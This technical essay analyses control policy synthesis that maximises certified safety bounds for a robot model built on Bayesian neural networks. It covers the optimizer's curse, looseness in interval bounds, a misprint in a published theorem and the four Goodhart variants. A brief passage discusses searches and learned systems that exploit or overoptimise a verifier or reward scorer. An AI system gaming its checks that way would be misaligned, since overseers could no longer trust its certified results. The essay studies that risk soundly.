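# Synthesising control policies that maximise certified safety bounds, and the risk of optimising against a verifier

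## What a certified safety bound is and what it means to maximise it

A control policy, also called a controller or strategy, is a rule that picks an action based on the current state of a system. For a wheeled robot, it sets how hard the motors push, and in which direction, given the robot's position and speed. Policy synthesis is the automatic construction of such rules, usually by a computer search through a large class of candidates. Where a bad action could injure somebody, test runs are weak evidence of safety, so one branch of control engineering tries to supply proofs instead. A verifier takes a policy and a mathematical model of the system and computes a certified lower bound, which is a number L with a proof that the probability of safe operation in the model is at least L.

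Engineers can compute L for an existing policy. They can also search for the policy with the highest certified bound, which often comes close to searching for the safest policy. However, a policy can have a high bound because it is safer or because its safety is easy to prove with the verifier's particular method. If the verifier has errors, a policy can also get a high bound by triggering them.

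### A robot crossing a room

For example, a small robot might have to cross a room to a doorway without touching the furniture. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly this problem as a benchmark, with a point mass in place of the robot. The state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. An action is two numbers, the force along each direction of the floor. For each state and action, the model gives the probabilities of the possible next states. The model might come from a physics textbook or from a neural network fitted to recordings of the robot, and it includes some noise because wheels slip.

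The specification is the formal statement of what counts as safe. For the robot, it defines a goal region G around the doorway, a safe region S of open floor, and a limit of N time steps. The robot must enter G at some step k ≤ N and stay in S at every step before k. The probability that it does so is called the reach-avoid probability. The specification requires the robot to reach G because a robot could avoid every collision by never moving.

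Every policy π then has three numbers attached to it.

- p(π), the true safety probability, is the chance that the physical robot in the actual room crosses as its owners require.
- p_M(π), the model safety probability, is the same chance computed inside the model, with the requirement as the specification states it.
- L(π), the certified lower bound, is the number that the verifier computes and that is supposed never to exceed p_M(π).

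Nobody observes p directly, and for many models nobody can compute p_M exactly, but a computer can calculate L. Wicker and colleagues point out that in their kind of learned model each prediction feeds the next, so the calculation of p_M has to pass a whole probability distribution through the network at every step, and the integrals have no closed form.

The distance between the truth and the certificate splits into two parts:

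p − L = (p − p_M) + (p_M − L)

The model gap is p − p_M. It can have either sign, since the real robot may be safer or less safe than the modelled one. The looseness of the bound is p_M − L. A verifier is sound if its output is always true of the model it was given, in which case the looseness is never negative.

### Why maximising cannot falsify a sound bound

Suppose that the verifier is sound for every policy in the class Π that the search covers. Then:

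1. For every policy π in Π, L(π) ≤ p_M(π).
2. The search returns some policy π̂, and π̂ belongs to Π.
3. Therefore L(π̂) ≤ p_M(π̂).

That is the whole argument, and the word "every" in line 1 carries it. Nothing depends on how the search works, how long it runs or how many policies it discards. Somebody who wanted to embarrass the verifier could run the search, and line 3 would still hold. Wicker and colleagues rely on this when they maximise their own bound. They make no claim to have found the best policy overall, but they do claim that its "true" reach-avoid probability stays above the improved bound. (The quantity they mean is p_M, the probability under their learned model.)

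Raising the certified bound L does not necessarily raise the model safety probability p_M. If a search raises L from 0.60 to 0.85, the final policy's p_M is at least 0.85, but the initial policy's p_M could have been 0.95.

Suppose instead that the engineers replace L with an estimate of p_M whose errors are as likely to be high as low. The estimate is right on average for a policy chosen beforehand, but too high on average for the policy with the highest estimate, because a policy reaches the top partly by being good and partly by having an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest illustration: three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value expects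 0.85 on average and gets zero. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. This is little help in the late stages of policy search, which compare policies that are nearly alike.

If a score is trustworthy only on average, one remedy is to optimise it less. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a "quantilizer", which draws at random from the top fraction f of some trusted distribution of options. If the average error over that distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate of the option drawn is at most c/f. With c = 0.001, drawing from the top 1 per cent allows an expected overestimate of up to 0.1. Drawing from the top 0.1 per cent allows up to 1, which guarantees nothing if the score is a probability. A sound bound never overestimates, so the search can optimise it without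 this restraint.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved an inequality that covers estimates and bounds alike. Their subject is learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded data, but the theorem holds for anyone who maximises a stand-in for the real objective. With p_M as the objective, L as the stand-in and π* as the policy with the highest p_M, it reads:

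p_M(π*) − p_M(π̂) ≤ min over π of [p_M(π*) − L(π)] + max over π of [L(π) − p_M(π)]

The left side is the safety lost by maximising L instead of p_M. The minimum on the right is small if at least one good policy gets a reasonably accurate score, but the maximum is small only if no policy's score is much too high. Buckman and colleagues stress this asymmetry because a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice of policy. Soundness keeps the maximum at or below zero, so only underestimation can cause a loss.

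### Where a certified policy can still be unsafe

All of this concerns the model and the specification as written. Four things can come between the argument and a safe robot.

The model may be wrong. If the recordings came from carpet and the room has a polished floor, L is a bound for carpet and may not hold in that room. Wicker and colleagues state that their results hold for one specific posterior, meaning one fitted version of their network model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes certifying advanced AI systems using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, gives a simple way to allow for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that provably meets an n-step specification in the model meets it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and a crossing of 50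 steps, that is 0.951. But ε has to hold in the states that the chosen policy visits, and a search that maximises L influences which states those are.

The computation may be unsound. A programming error, or rounding in a late decimal place, can push L above p_M for a few policies in a million. Checking random policies would probably miss them, but a search for high values of L is more likely to find them because the error raises their scores. Line 1 of the argument is then false, and line 3 is no longer supported.

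Some methods compute a statistical bound L from random trials and prove that, for any policy fixed in advance, L exceeds p_M with a probability of at most, say, 1 per cent. This guarantee applies to each policy separately and does not cover all of them at once, so a search that tries thousands of policies on the same trials tends to select one that did well partly by luck.

The specification may also omit something. Suppose the map marks the furniture but leaves out a dog asleep by the door. Even if the verifier is flawless and the model of the wheels is exact, L will still concern a different requirement from the one the robot's owners have in mind. In the gap formula, the omission contributes to p − p_M, as does any error in the modelled motion, and a better verifier corrects neither.

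### Two policies and a loose bound

Looseness is a different sort of trouble, because nobody certifies anything false. Consider two policies for the robot.

| Policy | p_M | L | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The search picks B because it has the better guarantee. Both certificates are true, but in the model B fails 7% of the time and A fails 1%. The inequality of Buckman and colleagues gives this loss exactly, since the minimum is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 and the maximum is 0.90 − 0.93 = −0.03, which sum to 0.06.

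A safety probability cannot exceed 1, so if a search finds a policy with a certified lower bound of L, that policy's safety probability in the model is at most 1 − L below the best achievable. This gap could be as large as 0.1 when L is 0.90, but it is negligible when L is 0.999. Loose bounds do the most harm when their values are intermediate.

A small error in the model makes the comparison worse for B. Looseness gives accidental protection against such errors, because a certificate still holds in the real world as long as the model overstates safety by no more than the looseness. Suppose the model overstates the safety of both policies by 0.05. Policy A then succeeds with probability 0.94, far above its certified 0.80. Policy B succeeds with probability 0.88, which is below its certified 0.90, so its certificate is false. Other things being equal, maximising L favours policies with little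 looseness, which have the least protection against a wrong model.

Preferring B can still be reasonable. An engineer who sees only the two values of L knows that A's model safety probability lies between 0.80 and 1, and B's between 0.90 and 1. If the robot needs a certified bound of at least 0.85 to run near people, only B qualifies. Buckman and colleagues defend a similar attitude, which they call the pessimism principle: choose the policy that does best in the worst world that the data leave plausible. This reasoning is strongest when A's value of L is low because too little is known about the world, for instance when L takes the worst case over many kinds of floor and the recordings hardly cover the part of the room that A crosses.

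It is much weaker when the low score comes from crude arithmetic. Then A's 0.80 isn't evidence of a problem with the robot. Engineers can run A in the model ten thousand times, see about 9,900 successes, and use their computing time to find a tighter bound for A. Pessimism can also go too far. Buckman and colleagues analysed a family of algorithms that penalise every departure from the policy that collected the data. The penalty can produce a valid but loose lower bound. When the penalty is high, the algorithm merely imitates the old policy, and even unlimited data does not guarantee that it will find the best one.

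### How interval bound propagation gets loose

Crude arithmetic often comes from interval bound propagation, a method that bounds a neural network's outputs with very little computation. It passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a range that contains every possible output. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the range entering a layer by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and offset b sends the centre to Wμ + b and the half-width to |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. For an activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the method applies the function to each end of the range separately. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network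 twice.

The result always contains the true outputs, so the method is sound, but the interval can be much wider than necessary. Suppose a network computes x − x for x in [0, 1] by making two copies of x and subtracting one from the other. The true output is always 0. After the copying layer, each copy has the range [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5. Subtraction has weights 1 and −1, so the new centre is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the new half-width is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The method therefore returns [−1, 1]. Intervals record the range of each number but not how the numbers vary together, so the calculation includes the impossible case where one copy is 1 and the other is 0.

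This problem affects policies that react to the robot's position. When the policy is itself a neural network, Wicker and colleagues first bound the actions it could take over a small patch of states, then push the patch and the range of actions through the model. Suppose that the robot's position along a wall is x, in [0, 1], that an action u moves it to x + u, and that a table occupies everything below −0.3. One policy steers in proportion to position, with u = −x/2. The next position is x/2, which lies in [0, 0.5], well clear of the table. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + [−0.5, 0] = [−0.5, 1], which overlaps the table, so the verifier cannot certify the step. Another policy uses u = −0.25 wherever the robot is. The next position then lies in [−0.25, 0.75], and interval arithmetic gives exactly that range, so the verifier certifies the step although the robot may pass within 0.05 of the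 table. A search that maximises the bound will choose the second policy, which ignores the robot's position, over the first, so something like the choice between A and B can arise without any bug.

Smaller patches reduce the overestimate. With patches 0.02 wide, the width that Wicker and colleagues used for position, the reacting policy's range is only 0.02 too wide at each step. But smaller patches take more computing time, because halving the width in all four dimensions of the state multiplies the number of patches by sixteen. Training can also reduce the overestimate. Gowal and colleagues report that the interval bound is often loose for arbitrary networks, but that networks adapt during training until it becomes much tighter.

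### Goodhart's law

Much of the worry about maximising a verifier's score is discussed as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Some of these fit the failures of certified policies better than others.

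Regressional Goodhart occurs when the score equals the goal plus noise, so that selecting for a high score also selects for noise. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it occurs when a search uses a statistical bound that is valid only for a policy fixed in advance. Looseness fits the description less well. It can be treated as noise, and selection does favour low looseness along with high safety, as with policy B, but this noise can only lower the score, so the winner's safety in the model is never below its score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimising is useless or harmful depends on the tails of the difference between measure and goal. Soundness removes the dangerous tail, where the score exceeds safety in the model. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the taxonomy, suggests that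 the regressional kind is irreducible error and not what Goodhart's law is about. That seems right for looseness, at least, because the search may miss a safer policy but the certificate misleads nobody about what it guarantees in the model.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low above their design limit. A learned model of the robot fails in this way if the top-scoring policy drives faster than the robot did in any recording. Rare verifier bugs are another example, since the score is right for ordinary policies and wrong for unusual ones that hardly anything but a search would find. Many gaps in specifications also lead to extremal Goodhart. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can track people's judgement in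 normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially frightening because weak optimisation may reveal no fault.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the system breaks the relation that made the score useful. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, someone who uses a wind model to site windmills may build so many that they change the wind. Similarly, the robot's model might assume that people step aside, because they did so while the robot was slow. A policy that relies on this at full speed changes what people do, which makes a previously accurate model wrong.

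Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals that works out how the score is computed and manipulates it. The standard illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A policy for steering round tables is not such an agent, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain candidates that implement adversarial strategies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of optimisation against a learned scorer, reports that its models were too weak to be expected to show the effect, and that its measurements might not carry over to stronger ones. An adversary could still defeat a verifier only through the model, the computation, the statistics or the specification. Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional,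 causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart to appear in roughly that order as optimisation gets stronger, so a verifier that holds up under a weak search has been tested against only the mildest variants.

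## Maximising a reach-avoid bound over a Bayesian neural network model

The point-mass robot of the previous section comes from two papers that carry out the kind of search described there. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) computed a lower bound on a policy's reach-avoid probability inside a neural network model of the robot, then altered the policy to raise the bound. Wicker and colleagues added a more exhaustive search and further tests in a 2023 version, which was published in a journal in 2024. Both papers report the policies' success rates in simulation as well as their certified bounds, so we can ask, at least roughly, how much of a higher bound came from a safer policy and how much from one that was easier to verify.

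### A model with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights and so predicts a single next state for each state and action. The designers choose a prior distribution, and conditioning it on the recordings D gives a posterior, p(w | D), which puts most of its probability on weights that fit the recordings. To predict the robot's next state from state x under action u, the model draws weights w from the posterior, computes the network's output f^w(x, u) and adds Gaussian noise. Plausible weights give nearly the same output where there are many recordings, and the predictions are more spread out elsewhere.

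This spread is useful when optimising a policy against the model. If a policy drives the robot into a part of the room that no recording covers, different weights send the robot to different places. Some of those places are probably unsafe, so the policy's model safety probability falls. In principle, then, a search that maximises this probability is discouraged from relying on regions without data. But this works only if the posterior accurately reflects what the data leave uncertain, and nobody can compute the exact posterior for networks like these. Wicker and colleagues use two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior with a list of sampled weight vectors, 250 or 500 of them in the main experiments. Variational inference fits a Gaussian distribution to the posterior, which takes less computation but tends to understate the uncertainty.

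### Working backwards from the goal

Let V_k(x) be the reach-avoid probability for a robot that is in state x at step k. At the last step this is trivial, because V_N(x) is 1 inside the goal region G and 0 everywhere else. At earlier steps V_k(x) is still 1 inside G and 0 in unsafe states, and for x in the safe region S

V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(x′) p(x′ | x, π_k(x)) dx′.

The value of a state is the average value of the states the robot might be in one step later. Repeating this calculation from step N back to step 0 gives V_0(x), which is p_M for a robot that starts at x.

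The integral has no closed form, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on V instead. They divide the state space into cells. For every cell q and step k, they compute a number K_k(q) that is no greater than V_k(x) for any state x in the cell. At the last step, K is 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for all others. The certified lower bound L for a robot that starts in q is K_0(q).

To get from step k+1 back to step k, pick a threshold v and consider the weights that take every state in q to cells where K_{k+1} is at least v, whatever the noise does within a range of ±ε in each dimension. Call this set of weights H. If the model draws its weights from H and the noise stays within range, the robot lands somewhere with a value of at least v. Therefore

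K_k(q) = v · η^n · P(H)

is a valid lower bound, where P(H) is the posterior probability of H, n is the number of state dimensions and η is the chance that the noise in one dimension stays within ±ε. The experiments use η = 0.99, which makes ε about 2.6 standard deviations. The general formula sorts the values of K_{k+1} into several intervals with end points v_0, v_1, v_2 and so on. It adds up one such term per interval, and each term uses the lower end:

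K_k(q) = Σ_i v_{i−1} · η^n · P(H_i).

Nobody can compute H exactly either. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for approximating it, to check whether small changes to an input can alter a network's output. The verifier draws a weight vector from the posterior and widens it by a margin in every direction to form a box of weights. Interval bound propagation then passes the whole cell, weight box and noise range through the network at once, producing a box of possible next states. The verifier accepts the weight box if K_{k+1} is at least v in every cell that the next-state box touches, and otherwise discards it. The accepted weight boxes all lie inside H, so their combined probability cannot exceed P(H). The verifier must also remove overlaps between these boxes, or it would count some of the probability twice and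 the bound could be too high.

Suppose that the robot has four state dimensions, that v = 0.8 and that the accepted boxes hold 0.9 of the posterior probability. The noise factor is 0.99^4 = 0.961, so

K = 0.8 × 0.961 × 0.9 = 0.69.

All three factors are pessimistic. Using 0.8 assumes that the robot gets only the threshold value, even if most of the cells it might reach have better values. Using 0.961 treats a run as failed if the noise leaves its range in any dimension, although a jolt of three standard deviations in the middle of an empty floor does no harm. Using 0.9 treats all other weights as failures, including weights that the verifier never sampled.

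The choice of v is a rule of thumb. In the printed algorithm, v is the highest value of K_{k+1} near the cell, so when v is 0.80, a weight box that might put the robot in a cell with value 0.79 contributes nothing. Wicker and colleagues note that the bound is valid for any v and that this choice worked well. The margin around the sampled weights is also largely a rule of thumb. In the conference paper, Wicker and colleagues used wider margins and more samples to raise the bound for a simulated car, but they warn that too wide a margin makes the interval arithmetic worse.

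Some arithmetic suggests why the margin matters when the posterior is Gaussian. A network with six inputs, 50 hidden units and four outputs, the size used in the main experiments, has 554 weights and biases. If they vary independently, a box that covers 99 per cent of each one's distribution contains 0.99^554 of the joint probability, less than half a per cent. To contain 90 per cent of the joint probability, a single box has to extend about 3.7 standard deviations either side of the mean in every dimension, and the interval calculation has to succeed for that entire box. So even a policy that is safe under nearly all plausible weights can get a poor bound.

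### Two ways to choose the policy

Wicker and colleagues call a policy maximally certified, or "max-cert", if no other policy has a higher K_0 in any cell. K depends on the cell size and the noise range, so halving the cell size may change which policy is max-cert, even if the robot and the room stay the same.

Their more exhaustive method is dynamic programming. It starts at the end of the run, where K is known, and works backwards. At each step and in each cell, it tries 100 candidate actions spread evenly over the possible forces. For each action it draws 250 weight vectors, computes the box of next states for each, finds the lowest value of K_{k+1} in each box, and averages the 250 results. The action with the highest average goes into a lookup table. The table holds one action for the whole cell, so the verifier does not have to bound how the action varies with position inside it. This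 removes one of the sources of looseness described in the previous section. The policy can still react to the robot's position because different cells can have different actions.

The average over 250 draws is an estimate, not a bound, and the method picks the highest of 100 such estimates, which tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse). If all 100 actions had a true value of 0.9 and each draw were either 0 or 1, each estimate would have a standard error of 0.019 and the highest would be about 0.05 too high. As printed, the algorithm returns the winning action and discards its estimate, so the certificate is unaffected as long as K for the chosen action comes from the weight-box calculation. A program that passed the winning estimate back to the previous step would accumulate the error over a run of fifty steps.

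Dynamic programming takes a lot of computation. With m cells along each of n state dimensions, t candidate values for each of c action dimensions and a horizon of N steps, the work grows as t^c · N · m^n. Even for a puck sliding on a flat floor, using 90 logical processor cores, training the initial policy and model took about 10 minutes, certifying a policy over 50 steps took 6 hours, and synthesis took 8 hours.

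For larger problems, the journal version trains neural networks as policies, one for each time step. Training minimises a surrogate loss that is easier to differentiate than K and should fall as K rises. The loss depends on the distances from the predicted next state to the set of states where K_{k+1} is high and to the set where it is low. Training also takes the worst case over a small neighbourhood of each state. The printed formula subtracts the distance to the high set and adds the distance to the low set, so minimising it as written would steer the system towards states where K_{k+1} is low. Presumably the signs are the wrong way round. Such a mistake would produce a bad policy but not a false certificate, because the verifier computes K for the trained policy. The conference paper also uses gradients, but applies them to the bound itself together with an ordinary reward for approaching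 the goal.

With neural policies, Wicker and colleagues could test in more dimensions, but they used a much easier specification. They looked only one step ahead and moved the goal at each step to guide the robot. They still obtained a bound of 0.5 in 48 dimensions, but the method cannot certify a whole state space of that size over many steps.

### The wrong index in Theorem 2

Theorem 2, which underlies the dynamic programming, contains an error that matters for soundness. It assigns each set of weights v_i, the upper end of its interval, whereas the formula for K above assigns v_{i−1}, the lower end. The error appears in the conference paper, the preprint and the journal version.

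As written, the recursion in Theorem 2 does not give a lower bound. Suppose the range of values is split into two intervals, from 0 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1, and consider a cell from which every plausible weight vector sends the robot into a wall. All the next states have a value of 0, so they fall in the lower interval. The cell gets 0 × 0.961 = 0 if the recursion uses the lower end of that interval, but 0.8 × 0.961 = 0.77 if it uses the upper end. In the second case, a robot that is certain to crash receives a certificate of 77 per cent.

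The v_i is almost certainly a misprint for v_{i−1}. The algorithm for certifying a policy multiplies the accepted probability by the threshold that every reached cell meets, and the algorithm for choosing actions takes the lowest value in the box of next states. Both agree with v_{i−1}. The appendix has the same slip in the proof of the basic bound, where one line uses v_i and the closing remark uses v_{i−1}. The final inequality of Theorem 2 still holds, because it concerns the K of the chosen policy, which the correct formula defines. The printed algorithms are therefore sound in this respect. However, someone who programmed the recursion directly from the theorem would have an unsound verifier, and a search that tries 100 actions in every cell and keeps the one that verifier scores highest. The verifier's errors would be largest for some of the most dangerous cells.

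### Did the policies get safer?

The main experiments use three layouts. V1 has one obstacle between the start and the goal, V2 adds two more that block off one side, and Zigzag has five interleaving triangles. For each layout, Wicker and colleagues first learned a policy using a reward for moving towards the goal and a penalty for being near obstacles. They then used dynamic programming with the same model to synthesise a max-cert policy.

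| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| V1 | max-cert | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| V2 | learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| V2 | max-cert | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | max-cert | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

Success is the share of 500 simulated runs that met the specification. The average bound is the mean of L over all cells, and coverage is the share of cells where L is above zero. The average bound rose by a factor of between 3.1 and 3.8. (The introduction to the paper claims that certified probabilities were eight to nine times higher in a planar navigation task, which does not match these averages.)

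Success rose along with the bound in every layout. This is evidence against the worst case, in which the search finds policies that are easy to certify but less safe than those they replace. The strength of the evidence depends on where the runs took place, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text says the plotted runs took place in the Bayesian network, but the caption for the max-cert policies says they took place in "the real environment". That would mean the equations of motion that generated the data, since there was no physical robot. The caption of the results table mentions only simulated trajectories. Runs in the learned model would show only that p_M went up, while runs in the original equations would also test whether the policies exploit errors in the model.

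The starting states of the 500 runs are also unclear. The plotted runs of the learned policies start from a single state, but the average bound covers the whole state space. The difference between 0.94 and 0.789 therefore can't be taken as the looseness of the bound, because the two numbers may describe different starting states.

The baseline is not ideal either. The learned policy's objective weighs the penalty for hitting an obstacle against progress, whereas the max-cert policy's objective counts a collision as failure. Wicker and colleagues attribute the max-cert policy's higher success rate to this difference, but any search that aimed at the specification might have gained as much. A comparison with a policy chosen for its simulated success in the model, without using a certificate, would be more informative because it would show how much safety, if any, the search gives up by maximising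 L instead of p_M. Neither paper includes this comparison.

The conference paper has a smaller experiment with a cleaner design. Wicker and colleagues ran 100 simulations per policy in the learned model, from random states near the goal, and averaged the bound over the cells where those runs started. Because the success rate and the average bound apply to the same model and starting cells, the difference between them estimates how loose the bound is.

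| Task | Success, before → after | Bound, before → after | Rise in bound | Rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, open floor | 0.738 → 0.986 | 0.444 → 0.960 | 0.515 | 0.248 |
| Car, Zigzag | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.786 → 0.855 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Hovercraft, open floor | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.668 → 0.971 | 0.303 | 0 |

The two columns on the right are subtractions from the published figures. For the puck, about half of the rise in the bound came from a safer policy, because synthesis corrected a learned controller that had applied too little force in one direction. The rest came from the new policy being easier to certify. For the car and the hovercraft, almost all of the rise came from easier certification, because the old policies already succeeded in all 100 runs. A hundred runs can miss a failure rate of two or three per cent, but that is small next to a rise of 0.303.

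The search therefore adapted the policies to the verifier to a large extent, but in these three tasks this caused no loss of safety detectable in simulation. The higher bounds still help an engineer who needs a proof, but very little of the increase in the hovercraft's bound from 0.67 to 0.97 reflects an actual improvement in safety.

### How far the bound moves when the policy stays the same

In the conference paper's obstacle task, the region directly behind the obstacle gets a bound of 0, although the sampled runs from there reach the goal safely. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the method's conservatism. A cell with a bound of 0 may therefore be dangerous or just hard to analyse, and both kinds count as uncovered in the coverage figures.

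The depth experiments show roughly how large the effect is. Wicker and colleagues fitted models with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units each, and certified a learned policy with each model over half of the V1 state space. The models fitted the data about equally well and the policies looked much alike, but the average bound was 0.811 with one layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Repeating the three-layer certification with more samples of the weights took 1.5 times as long and raised the average bound to 0.867. In many cells, the bound rose from 0 to above 0.6.

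The robot, the model and the policy were unchanged, so the gain of 0.246 came entirely from a more careful verifier. It took the three-layer model from the lowest bound to one higher than the single-layer model's original bound. In V2, policy synthesis raised the average bound by 0.405 in total. The two experiments differ in layout and network, so the comparison is rough, but looseness in the bounds is clearly large enough to change which of two policies a search prefers. More computing time for the verifier or better algorithms would reduce the problem. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) enlarged the accepted regions of weights step by step, guided by the network's gradient, and reported bounds up to 40 per cent tighter than earlier methods. They tested image classifiers, not controllers.

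### Each further step costs four per cent

One kind of looseness grows with the number of steps to the goal. Since P(H) cannot exceed 1, the formula implies that K_k(q) is at most η^n times the highest K_{k+1} that the robot can reach. In four dimensions, each further step therefore multiplies the bound by at most 0.961. The bound can be at most 0.67 for a cell ten steps from the goal, 0.45 at twenty steps, and 0.13 at fifty steps, the horizon in the experiments. These limits follow from the published formula, but Wicker and colleagues do not report them as a finding.

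A longer route therefore gets a lower bound even if it is perfectly safe. Suppose the robot can pass close to a table in 8 steps or take a detour of 14 steps. On the short route, there is one step at which 15 per cent of the posterior probability is on weights that lead to a collision with the table. On the detour, no plausible weights lead to a collision. If the verifier loses nothing elsewhere, the bound is 0.85 × 0.961^8 = 0.62 for the short route and 0.961^14 = 0.57 for the detour. A search for the highest bound chooses the short route, even though in the model it fails about 15 per cent of the time and the detour hardly ever fails.

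A wider noise range would weaken the bias. If η is raised from 0.99 to 0.999, ten steps reduce the bound by only 4 per cent in total. But ε then grows from 2.6 to 3.3 standard deviations, which widens every box of next states, so the verifier accepts fewer weight boxes where space is tight. The best setting depends on the room, and a poor one favours some routes over others for reasons unrelated to safety.

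It is hard to tell whether the bias shaped the published policies, because some published averages do not fit the formula very well. For the max-cert policy in V1, the average bound over all cells is 0.789 and the share of cells with a positive bound is 0.808, so those cells average 0.789 / 0.808 = 0.976. No cell outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961. Even if every cell outside the goal were a single step from it, about 40 per cent of the cells with a positive bound would have to lie inside the goal to produce that average. The same division gives 0.979 for the learned policy in Zigzag. The hovercraft's 0.971 in the conference paper is also too high, unless many of its starting cells were in the goal.

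Perhaps goal cells do weigh that heavily in the averages, or perhaps the program did not apply the noise factor as printed. If it did not, the bias towards short routes would mostly disappear, but part of the proof would fail, because the verifier would leave out up to 4 per cent of the probability at every step. The reported bounds could then exceed p_M.

### A more confident model gives a higher bound

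So far the model has been fixed. Wicker and colleagues also compared their two approximations to the posterior on the V1 layout.

| Policy | Inference method | Simulated success | Average bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned | variational inference | 0.832 | 0.399 | 0.696 |
| learned | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| max-cert | variational inference | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.851 |
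| max-cert | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |

With variational inference the learned policy had a bound 1.88 times as high. The two learned policies may differ somewhat, since the learning loop fits policy and model together, but Wicker and colleagues attribute the gap to the variational model's uncertainty about the robot's motion, which was five to ten times lower than the other model's. When the plausible weights give more similar predictions, more of them pass the verifier's test together. Wicker and colleagues call the resulting bound tighter, but each bound concerns the safety probability in its own model, so a higher bound can simply mean that the model is overconfident. An engineer who tried several inference methods and kept the one with the best certificate would tend to select the method that understates uncertainty most. The soundness argument does not rule this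 out, because it assumes that the model stays fixed while the search varies the policy.

Synthesis closed the gap between the methods and slightly reversed their order. The max-cert policy from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the higher bound (0.789 against 0.762) but the lower success rate (0.94 against 1.00). If the runs used the original equations of motion, the policy with the higher bound was less safe, at least from the starting states tested. If each policy ran in its own learned model, the perfect success rate may partly reflect a model that understates the uncertainty.

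In the one test that bears on this, a badly fitted model did not inflate the bounds. Wicker and colleagues stopped variational training after different numbers of passes through the data. The model trained for 10 passes made large errors in predicting ten steps ahead, while the models trained for 250 and 1,500 passes came close to the true motion. The bounds improved as the fit improved. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one layout and one kind of model error.

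The main experiments also carry a risk because synthesis changed the policy without updating the model. The robot had gathered the model's training data by following the learned policy, after some random actions at the start. If the max-cert policy takes the robot where the learned policy seldom went, a posterior with only a fifth or a tenth of the uncertainty it should have will greatly understate how wrong the model may be there. In the appendix to the conference paper, Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that flawed posterior beliefs can make the certified probabilities differ from the true ones.

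### New physics at every step

Even with an exact posterior, the model would still make one questionable assumption by drawing a new set of weights at every time step. Wicker and colleagues note that this is common practice, and it allows the recursion to treat each step separately. But the weights represent facts about the robot and the room, such as how slippery the floor is, which may be unknown but don't change at every time step.

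Assuming that new weights are drawn at every step can make p_M too low. Suppose a robot has to make ten moves, and the same weights, which together have 10 per cent of the posterior probability, lead to a collision at each one. The robot survives all ten moves with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 if the weights are redrawn at every step, but with probability 0.9 if they are unknown but constant, because weights that avoid a collision on the first move also avoid one on the other nine.

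Drawing new weights at each step can also make p_M too high, which is worse. Suppose the posterior assigns a probability of 30 per cent to the floor pushing the robot left, and the robot hits the table only if it is pushed left on all five steps of the passage. With new weights at each step, that happens with probability 0.3^5 = 0.0024, so p_M is 0.998. With constant weights, the robot hits the table 30 per cent of the time. After five noise factors, the certified bound could still be as high as 0.82, against a real chance of 0.70. The proof is correct for the model with changing weights, so the error lies in the gap between p and p_M. A search that maximises L will tend to select routes where safety depends on errors cancelling from step to step. To certify a policy for constant but unknown physics, a verifier would have to follow each box of weights through the entire run, and the intervals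 could widen over all fifty steps.

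## Learning a policy together with a supermartingale certificate

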